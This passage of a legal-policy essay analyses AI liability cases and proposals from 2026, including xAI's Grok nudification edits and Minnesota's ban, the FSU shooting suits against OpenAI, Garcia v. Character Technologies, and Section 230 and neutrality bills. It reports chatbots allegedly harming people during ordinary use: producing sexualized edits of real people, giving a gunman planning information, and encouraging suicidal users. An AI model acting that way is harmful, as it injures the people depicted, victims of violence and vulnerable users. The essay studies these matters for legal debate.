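xAI's position as plaintiff is consistent with its position as defendant. In both, the person who types the request is responsible for the picture, and in a Minnesota case it called Grok's output "images and videos that users create". The difficulty lies in the evidence it uses against Harwood. To show that he was at fault, xAI stressed that its software recognized and refused his requests. It also said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. After that, it can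 hardly argue that it has no way of knowing what its users ask for.

### Hosting a picture and making one

When someone makes a fake picture with another company's software and uploads it to X, X is hosting a user's finished work. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, considers this X's strongest claim to Section 230 protection. Victims can still ask for the picture's removal, but they will struggle to hold X liable for hosting it.

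Grok's edited pictures differ from content that users supply. The user's photograph showed a clothed person, and Grok added the undressed body that makes the picture unlawful. Under the material-contribution test in *Roommates.com*, this counts heavily against xAI.

xAI's best answer is that it only followed orders. The Ninth Circuit's example in *Roommates.com* was a website that cuts the word "not" from a user's sentence, and there the website decides to make the cut. Grok's user decides. Copyright law's rule on volitional conduct would give this argument some force, since in *Cablevision* the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But Section 230 withholds protection from anyone responsible "in part", so the user's guilt does not clear the company. A user's few words also describe a picture without containing one. The Reuters journalist who asked Meta's tool for an ad about 10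 percent a week had at least written the false claim himself.

Villanueva discusses Grok's answers about whether a video is real, but a precedent he cites also applies to its edited photographs. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the Fourth Circuit allowed claims over errors that a company had allegedly introduced while processing public records. Under that approach, a court would treat the original photograph and Grok's edited version as separate information, and X could be immune for the first and liable for the second.

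### Amazon v. Perplexity: who does the accessing?

A ruling on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, seems at first to favor xAI. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

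The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) set that order aside on August 4. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which Judge Milan Smith took to mean a person. The assistant, he wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He then had to decide who had used it. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the user had accessed the store with the assistant's help. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how this law applies to AI agents.

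xAI could argue that Grok is likewise a tool and that the user made the picture with it. But the word "whoever" includes companies, so the ruling depended on how the connection worked. Perplexity's computers stayed outside Amazon's. xAI's computers produced the pictures and, on X, published them too. The hacking law is also mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favor. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the opinion creates no new regime for AI agents and does not address tort claims such as negligence.

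The idea that software is not a person could even help victims. If Grok cannot be responsible for anything itself, then either the user or the company must have contributed what the edit added to the photograph. The user did not draw those additions, so the company may be responsible for them.

### xAI compared with the telephone company

In *Anderson*, Donald Jackson composed and recorded his own accusations, and the telephone company added nothing to them. The case is a poor precedent for Grok's edited photographs because Grok produced most of what made them harmful.

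Who controls the communication depends on how the user reached Grok. On X, xAI's software posted the finished picture where anyone could see it, while Jackson's listeners had to dial his number. When Grok returns a picture only to the person who asked for it, as with the plaintiff whose father allegedly altered her photographs, the user decides whether anyone else sees it. xAI then has a better claim to be a bystander to the distribution, although it still made the picture.

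xAI has no duty to serve. Its terms forbid these pictures, and it closes accounts by the tens of thousands.

xAI's software must process each photograph and request before it can respond, so monitoring does not require anyone to listen in on a private conversation. Courts should still be careful about treating xAI's reports to the authorities as proof of what it knew, because a company could then protect itself by monitoring less. It is fairer to ask what xAI did about a public feature producing such pictures at the rate the campaign group estimated, and how quickly it could have restricted the feature.

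### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota has tried to avoid the question of authorship. Its House File 1606, which passed with one vote against it and became law on May 7, 2026, forbids companies to let users "nudify" people. The law defines this as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. The law exempts tools that depend on a human creator's substantial skill and judgment, such as ordinary photo-editing software.

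Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets someone use its service in this way. A hundred pictures could cost the company $50 million. The state does not have to prove that the company knew about the picture or was careless. Victims can also sue.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" (Cortright, 2026, *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*). American courts rarely uphold laws that single out speech for its content. xAI also objected that the law makes no exception for political or artistic value, or for people who consent, and gave the example of a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. It added that the penalties would fall even on companies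 that prohibit such pictures and enforce the prohibition.

Minnesota's lawyers answered that the law regulates a tool and leaves its users free to express the same idea by other means. They said that nobody would mistake a parody for a real photograph, and that a consenting adult can take a nude picture instead. Their argument about consent is weak because a surgeon might want to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction. The state's best point is that removing pictures afterwards does little good if the harm begins when the software makes them, and that xAI can switch the feature off.

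The argument about tools has put both sides in awkward positions. To show that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, Minnesota's lawyers wrote that "facilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does", referring to xAI's image generator. They cited *Dyroff*, a Section 230 case that Judge Seeborg relied on to dismiss the suit against Meta in *Suddeth*. xAI could quote the state's statement in its defense against the victims suing it, but it would weaken that defense if it claimed the pictures as its own expression. It has argued that it does not need to show any speech of its own, because the law restricts too much speech by others. Minnesota replied that xAI is poorly suited to represent users whom it bans and sues.

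No judge has settled these arguments. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block the law before it took effect, reasoning in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) that a company that waits nearly three months to ask for help is probably not facing immediate harm. On September 4 he refused a longer injunction, mainly because xAI's delay suggested that it would suffer no irreparable harm. He also thought the public interest favored the state, and he left the constitutional issues, which he called "complex," for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The U.S. Justice Department had by then filed in support of xAI.

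The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments, if any, persuaded the judges.

Kosseff's article focuses on whether the First Amendment allows a penalty without proof of a guilty state of mind. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew its contents, because booksellers would otherwise stock only what they had inspected. An AI company could likewise block harmless pictures of people in swimwear. But xAI's software makes each picture itself, whereas a bookseller cannot read every book. A rule that penalized companies only for failing to take reasonable precautions would remove much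 of xAI's objection and still apply to a service that took hardly any.

### Virginia and Oregon sue over the product

Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on November 23, 2026. The states argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. Oregon also accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Baltimore had already sued under consumer protection law.

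If a company falsely advertises a product as safe, the false statement is its own, no matter who made the pictures, so Section 230 should not block that claim. The claim about missing safeguards is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because xAI can argue that the states are really blaming it for what users created. A court would then have to decide who made the pictures.

Consumer protection law also leaves a gap in the most serious Grok cases, because it mainly protects people who buy or use a product, and the person in the photograph may have done neither.

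## The Florida State University shooting suit: a chatbot as the other party to the conversation

A telephone company is not liable to the victim of a robbery planned over the telephone, because it connected the call and took no part in the conversation. A person who plans a crime by questioning a chatbot is talking to the AI company's own software. A federal court in Florida must now decide how much that difference matters, in suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University.

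### The suits and OpenAI's answer

The attack killed two people in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, pleaded not guilty. State officials say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and when and where on campus he would find the most victims.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner spent months talking with ChatGPT about mass shootings, how lethal his weapons were, and when the student union was busiest. In her complaint, she calls the chatbot a co-conspirator and objects that it never flagged the conversations (Claims Journal, 2026). She also accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn the public of its risks. Madison Askins,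 another victim, filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in July. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could have found on the internet. In September it asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi answered that the First Amendment does not excuse OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October OpenAI sought to dismiss three suits, adding that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is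 not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also opened a criminal investigation. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if the bot were a person, his office would charge it with murder (Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*). That comparison omits intent. A librarian who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest commits no crime unless she means to help him kill people there. The law doesn't recognize intent in software, so prosecutors would need to find it within OpenAI.

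### What "passive" meant in Twitter v. Taamneh

The leading American case on communication services and violence is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their sites for years, and their algorithms had recommended its videos.

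The Court took its three-part test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the accounts for her companion's trade in stolen goods. She was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, although she knew nothing about it beforehand.

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that injured somebody.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful.
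3. The defendant knowingly gave substantial help to the wrong itself.

Courts weigh the two halves of the third part together, so a defendant who gave little help must have known more, and one who knew little must have helped more. The family met the first two parts but not the third, and all nine justices ruled for the companies.

The Court considered the companies "passive" even though their computers sorted and recommended content. The companies dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with everybody else. Their algorithms matched any kind of content with whoever was likely to watch it, and the companies screened very little before users posted it. The family mainly complained that the companies had not done enough to remove ISIS, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance", a failure to act. Somebody who sues over a failure to act needs particularly strong evidence of both help and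 knowledge. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a mail carrier could be liable for delivering criminals' letters, and any communications company could be liable for crimes by customers it knew about and had not cut off. The Court knew of no duty to cut such customers off.

That is close to the telephone company's position in *Anderson*, and it also covers companies that have no duty to serve. It would easily protect OpenAI if Ikner had used ChatGPT only to store his notes.

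### Why answering questions is harder to call passive

The Court noted that the family had not alleged that ISIS planned the nightclub attack on the companies' sites, or that the companies gave ISIS special treatment or "words of encouragement". In the Florida suits, the plaintiffs allege that the gunman planned his attack with ChatGPT itself. Unlike a telephone line, a chatbot can also encourage people. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a survey of these suits published at the University of Minnesota, quotes ChatGPT telling Zane Shamblin "you did good" on the morning he died by suicide.

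Joshi's complaint makes two accusations that a court should treat differently. The first is that OpenAI failed to flag the conversations, which is a failure to act, like the one in *Taamneh*. The second is that ChatGPT told Ikner things that helped him, which is an act by the service itself. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT answered him as it would have answered anybody, just as the recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh* treated all videos alike. But those algorithms delivered videos that ISIS had made, while ChatGPT wrote its answers in response to Ikner's questions.

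To judge how much the answers helped, courts following *Halberstam* weigh the nature of the act, the amount of help, the defendant's presence, its relationship with the wrongdoer, its state of mind and how long the help lasted. Months of conversation count against OpenAI. Information that a gunman could have found with a search engine, or by standing outside the student union at noon, counts in its favor. OpenAI's state of mind also counts in its favor, unless the plaintiffs can show that somebody there understood what Ikner was doing.

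Winning that argument would not end the suits. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, though it drew on general principles of aiding and abetting. Claims for a defective product or a careless failure to warn do not require proof that the company knowingly helped a criminal.

### What a carrier may hear and what a chatbot must read

Telephone companies do not know what their customers say partly because the law limits when they may listen. Section 2511 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the federal Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to intercept other people's calls. A telephone company's staff may do so only as far as their work requires, to provide the service or protect the company's rights and property. A company serving the public may not use "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks. If an operator accidentally hears evidence of a crime,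 the company may tell the police, but it would break the law by listening to customers' calls in search of crimes.

The same section allows a party to a conversation to record it. OpenAI has a strong claim to be a party, because users address their prompts to its service and its software replies. Its software also has to process every prompt, so OpenAI cannot argue, as a telephone company can, that the law kept it from listening.

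OpenAI can still argue that processing a message is different from knowing what it means, and that no employee read Ikner's messages. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg was prepared to treat what Meta's software had received as Meta's knowledge, but the advertisements there were absurd on their face. Ikner's questions were less obvious signs of danger. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) goes through the questions that Joshi's complaint presents as warnings. Most people who think about suicide never shoot anyone, plenty of people are curious about the attempts to assassinate President Trump, and a student who asks what would happen after a campus shooting may be afraid of one.

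Reason also points out that ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when a later one began. Unless the product carries old chats forward, the software receives a question about busy hours without the earlier conversation about suicide, and no part of the system processes the two together. The company may still have both on file under the same account.

The court would need evidence of what the memory feature had kept, whether any filter had reacted, and whether a person had looked at the result. In its September motion, OpenAI also claims more than it needs to by saying it could not have known of the plan. It would be much easier to show only that nobody at the company knew, since OpenAI's own computers had handled every message.

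### A duty to warn, and what it would cost

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. States differ on how far they follow the ruling.

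Some people confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and the company has their exact words in writing. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge how serious a threat is, and has perhaps a few dozen patients. *Tarasoff* also involved a particular woman to warn. If the Florida complaints are right about the questions Ikner asked, but he never said what he intended, OpenAI would have had to infer the threat from those questions before it could warn anyone.

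A duty to find such threats would require providers to search everyone's conversations. If a service handled 500 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would send the police 5,000 false reports every day. Many would be about novelists, frightened students and people in despair who had never threatened anyone. Some of those in despair would stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who had no one else to tell.

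Federal law on child sexual abuse images avoids part of this difficulty. It requires online services to report apparent cases they learn of, but not to search for them. A similar rule for violence could require a report once a trained employee has reviewed a conversation and concluded that somebody is in imminent danger. OpenAI says it already notifies the police of imminent threats, according to Claims Journal, and a separate federal law lets communications companies give messages to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A company could avoid the duty, however, by employing fewer reviewers.

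The privacy objection does not apply to the other half of Joshi's complaint, however. A chatbot that, after a long exchange about shooting people, declines to discuss when a building will be most crowded does not report the user to anyone. The drawback is that users with innocent reasons for asking would have to look the answer up elsewhere.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: product, service or speech

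The standard of liability depends largely on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless (strict liability), while a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. If the chatbot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment may block either claim.

Older cases treated the contents of books as speech and aeronautical charts as products, and a chatbot resembles both. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after eating mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the chart cases and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

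Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first important ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in Orlando on May 21, 2025. The ruling takes its facts from the complaint. Sewell Setzer began using the Character A.I. app at 14. He talked mainly with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after one of the chatbots asked him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the technology.

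The complaint describes design features such as characters that stammered, showed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. The company rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. Users could write their own characters, but the complaint alleges that these relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, which would make it hard to blame the users for what the characters said.

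The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage because, Futurism reported, the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress but refused to rule out that Google had aided the company, so a business that only supplies computers and money for a chatbot cannot count on early dismissal.

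FIRE, a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication and for finding and creating knowledge, and warns of the consequences if AI output has no protection. The worry is reasonable, since a government that could freely punish chatbot answers could stop people reading about subjects it disliked. But protection need not cover every answer. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide.

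Conway refused to allow the early appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, still listed the case as active in February, perhaps because the settlement was not yet final. No appeals court has reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges need not follow it.

Most of the chatbot rulings of 2026 have been about procedure. In February a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review. The order's title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is a name for the group, not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. In April, Judge Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the mother's case in state court to go first, and Seeborg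 wrote that the company had "repeatedly misstate[d] the law", Courthouse News reported.

A plaintiff does not have to show that a chatbot is a product. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms are not products but let children's negligence claims against them proceed. The First Amendment does not always block claims either, even when they concern instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession and says it trains its models to refuse requests for that kind of help.

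Conway's distinction gives OpenAI a reply to either claim the Florida plaintiffs might emphasize. If they emphasize what ChatGPT told Ikner about weapons and busy hours, OpenAI can say that they are attacking facts, the part of a chatbot most like the mushroom encyclopedia. If they emphasize the missing safeguards, they have a better claim about design, but OpenAI can say that they are blaming it for not stopping a stranger's crime. They may be able to answer both objections by arguing that the safeguards and the answers should be considered together, because a system that uses everything a user has typed to reply helpfully could use the same material to decide when to stop answering.

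## Proposals to change the rule: neutrality duties and liability shields

In the Florida suits, a judge must fit a chatbot into rules that courts made for books, dangerous products and accomplices. Congress or a state legislature could write a new rule instead, and lawmakers, researchers and the White House all proposed ideas in 2026. The telephone company had to serve everybody and, partly for that reason, was seldom held liable for what its customers said. Most of the new proposals contain only half of that arrangement. Some would make AI providers treat their customers equally without shielding them from liability in exchange. Others would shield the companies that develop models without making them serve anyone.

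### Equal treatment for firms that rent a model

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center, drafts an equal-treatment duty that would help businesses that build apps on another company's model. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 percent of spending on this kind of model access in 2025. All three also sell their own apps.

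Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also selling its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase never went through, but some of Windsurf's users had already left.

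The sample bill would bar providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. Ramzanali and Rajan took this language from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulates telephone companies. The bill would also forbid practices such as charging customers for switching to another model, favoring affiliated firms when computing capacity runs short, and using an app's confidential business information to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service if the difference was reasonable.

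The rule's reach depends heavily on the words "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan think the rule would have kept Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could answer that a customer about to join its chief rival is not in the same situation as its other customers. The bill expressly covers customers that the provider owns or invests in, but has no comparable clause for customers that a competitor is buying.

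In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) presented the idea of a neutrality duty to a Senate subcommittee on July 30 and traced it to the telegraph. Samuel Morse's company adopted a bylaw in 1846 that the first to come should be served first, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". Connecticut extended its telegraph laws to telephones in 1879 by inserting the words "or telephone". In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission stopped AT&T from discriminating against other companies' equipment, which opened the way for answering machines and modems.

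Neither the blueprint nor the testimony offers providers any protection from liability in return, which could expose them to suits from both sides, like the telegraph company in *Klein*. Suppose an app that runs on a rented model falsely accuses a cashier of theft, and she complains to the provider. If it cuts off the app, the app's owner may sue for discrimination if Congress lets private parties enforce the rule, as the blueprint suggests it could. If it does nothing, she may sue for libel.

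Ramzanali and Rajan want an exception for fraud, security risks and unlawful activity, which should cover many such cases. But under their sample text, nothing in the section requires a provider to, among other things, "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses providers from policing misuse, though the aim was to let them do it. A one-line change could fix this, but it would still be unclear whether a single unproven libel complaint counts as illegal activity.

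### Refusing dangerous uses

Providers refuse some requests because they think the answers could help someone do harm. The Vanderbilt rule would still allow a provider to refuse to write malware for anybody, because that policy treats all customers alike. Disputes would arise where a provider makes exceptions. If it lets an established laboratory ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses but turns away an unknown startup, the startup could claim to be similarly situated, and the provider would have to defend its vetting in court.

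Making language models full common carriers would go much further. The argument for it is that telephone companies were allowed to charge for access but not to decide who could make a lawful call or what services other firms could build on the network. On this view, AI providers should charge whatever customers will pay, and a customer who has paid for an answer should be free to use it for any lawful purpose, including distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Prices would probably rise at first, because a provider that sold below cost would be subsidizing its future competitors.

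The comparison with common carriers works for price and access, but a model has to produce the answer, and the provider often cannot tell from a question whether the use will be lawful. Distillation adds another difficulty, since someone can copy a model's abilities without copying its refusals of dangerous requests. The argument also leaves out liability. Its supporters would have to explain why a company that must sell to everyone, and whose software writes the words, should bear the risk of a libel suit, or why the victim should bear the loss instead.

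### The First Amendment objection

In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that government control over what models say would violate the First Amendment. He compares an AI company to a newspaper editor because the company chooses the training text, sets the training objectives, and decides what the model should refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a social media company's selection and ranking of posts as expression. Barthold therefore rejects attempts to get around the First Amendment by calling digital services utilities or common carriers.

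One of his examples is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google because they understood that its choices had led to the pictures, and Google paused the generation of images of people.

*Moody* supports the paper's argument less firmly than the paper suggests. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the two state laws were valid, and Barthold concedes that the passage about curation was not strictly necessary to the ruling. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model, and Judge Conway relied on that question in *Garcia*. Barthold answers with a 1995 case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, whose organizers had First Amendment protection even though they let almost anyone march. But the marchers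 were people with messages of their own, so the case is weaker support for the claim that software's answers are speech.

Barthold's objection would be strong against a law that made a model answer every lawful question, but it is much weaker against a law about prices and service. He accepts that a person can support vigorous antitrust enforcement and still treat a model's output as speech. Anthropic did not drop Windsurf because it objected to the tool's output. A provider that refused to power a political party's campaign app would have a better constitutional argument. The Vanderbilt bill has no clause for that case, although a court could find the refusal reasonable.

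### Can output be the company's speech and someone else's content?

A provider might use the First Amendment to resist a neutrality law by describing the output as its own expression, and use Section 230 to resist a libel suit by describing the output as information that someone else provided.

Social media companies make both arguments, which do not contradict each other in principle. The editor of an anthology expresses something by choosing poems, even though other people wrote them. Still, the Third Circuit used one argument to reject the other in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which is unrelated to the bishop's case. A ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video about it. The court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. In *Dyroff*, the Ninth Circuit had taken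 the opposite view of recommendations.

An AI provider is in a harder position than TikTok because the same facts bear on both its First Amendment argument and its claim to immunity. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18 that a provider selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters with which it runs. Barthold relies on much the same choices to show that the company is expressing itself. Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that these choices make the company largely responsible for creating the output, and that it therefore has no immunity for that output. A provider that wins a First Amendment case on Barthold's theory should expect the next plaintiff to use its brief to argue against immunity.

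A provider could avoid the conflict by relying on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a card before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the American recipient's right to read it, not on the Peking publisher's rights. A provider could likewise defend its users' right to receive answers without claiming to be the author. But it would still need a separate reason for calling an invented accusation someone else's information.

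A provider that claimed the output as its own speech could still have to pay damages for libel. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights, yet they lose libel cases when the plaintiff proves fault.

### The White House's shield for developers

On March 20, 2026, two days after Carson testified, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends that Congress pass a law overriding burdensome state AI laws. Among other things, states could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

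The idea resembles the telephone rule because the person who misuses the service answers for the misuse. But developers, like websites since 1996, would have no duty to serve anyone in return for this protection. Another recommendation is that Congress stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

How much protection they would get depends on words that the document leaves undefined. A state fine is clearly a penalty, but a court order to pay damages to a victim may not be. Steve Kramer's robocalls fit the phrase "a third party's unlawful conduct," but the overviews in which Google accused two Munich publishers do not, because no third party had made that accusation. Whether the phrase covers Grok's edited photographs would be disputed, since the user asked for them and xAI's software produced them.

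The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws against fraud and those that protect consumers and children. Minnesota's nudification ban would be an obvious target for preemption because it is aimed at one use of technology. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under ordinary consumer law, which the framework would leave in force unless the line about third parties takes priority. The framework has no rule for such conflicts. The law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear what the third-party line would override. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, criticizes the limits on state law as broad and unclear.

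Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had warned senators in a coalition letter that February that sweeping away state laws would recreate what followed Section 230, on a larger scale. Carson developed the point in testimony, arguing that if Congress stops states from acting and puts nothing in place of their laws, courts cannot work out liability rules case by case, and the industry gains an interest in keeping the gap. This is a serious objection to a broad shield, but less so to a narrow one that protects a developer only when its customer supplied the unlawful part.

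By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the recommendation, and the three leading bills on advanced AI took the opposite approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws.

### Bills that would make AI companies easier to sue

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023. The Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* explains that the bill would withhold Section 230 immunity in claims based on generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* welcomed the objection and argued that the bill's poor drafting would damage the whole internet.

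Carson thinks that the existing text already excludes a model's output, but he wants Congress to settle the matter before a court gives AI the broad immunity that *Zeran* gave websites. He urged the committee to pass legislation from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin that would make the exclusion explicit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* announced a bill from the same two senators that would let victims sue under federal product liability law. Neither that bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had become law by December 2026.

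Excluding AI providers from immunity would change little when a model invents an accusation, because the material-contribution test probably already denies immunity in that case. It would matter most when the user supplies the unlawful content and the software only translates it or corrects its grammar. Carson would keep the protection for websites that host what users have made with AI tools, and a good bill would have to make that distinction explicit.

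*Statement of Daphne Keller* (Keller, 2026), from the same hearing, defends Section 230 without discussing AI. Its best evidence is the cost of winning a lawsuit. The video sites Veoh and YouTube both won similar copyright suits, which Section 230 does not block, but YouTube spent more than $100 million on lawyers and Veoh went bankrupt. A law that takes away a defense AI companies could use early in a lawsuit would presumably also hurt small companies most.

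Another witness, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggested that if Congress changes Section 230, it should make the protection "conditional" on duties such as privacy and transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Carson proposed similar legal protection for AI companies that pass an independent review. These ideas come closer to the telephone company's arrangement than anything else before Congress. However, a company would earn its protection by being careful or open, and could still turn customers away.

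Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on the day of the hearing. The draft, called the Trump America AI Act, differs sharply from what the White House recommended two days later. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, it would repeal Section 230 after two years, impose a duty of care on developers, and divide liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their models. Barthold objects that when the product is speech, a duty of care is "a duty to censor", and makes the same objection to an Illinois bill, H.B. 5044. That objection is too broad for libel, because publishers already have to take reasonable care before printing an accusation against a private person.

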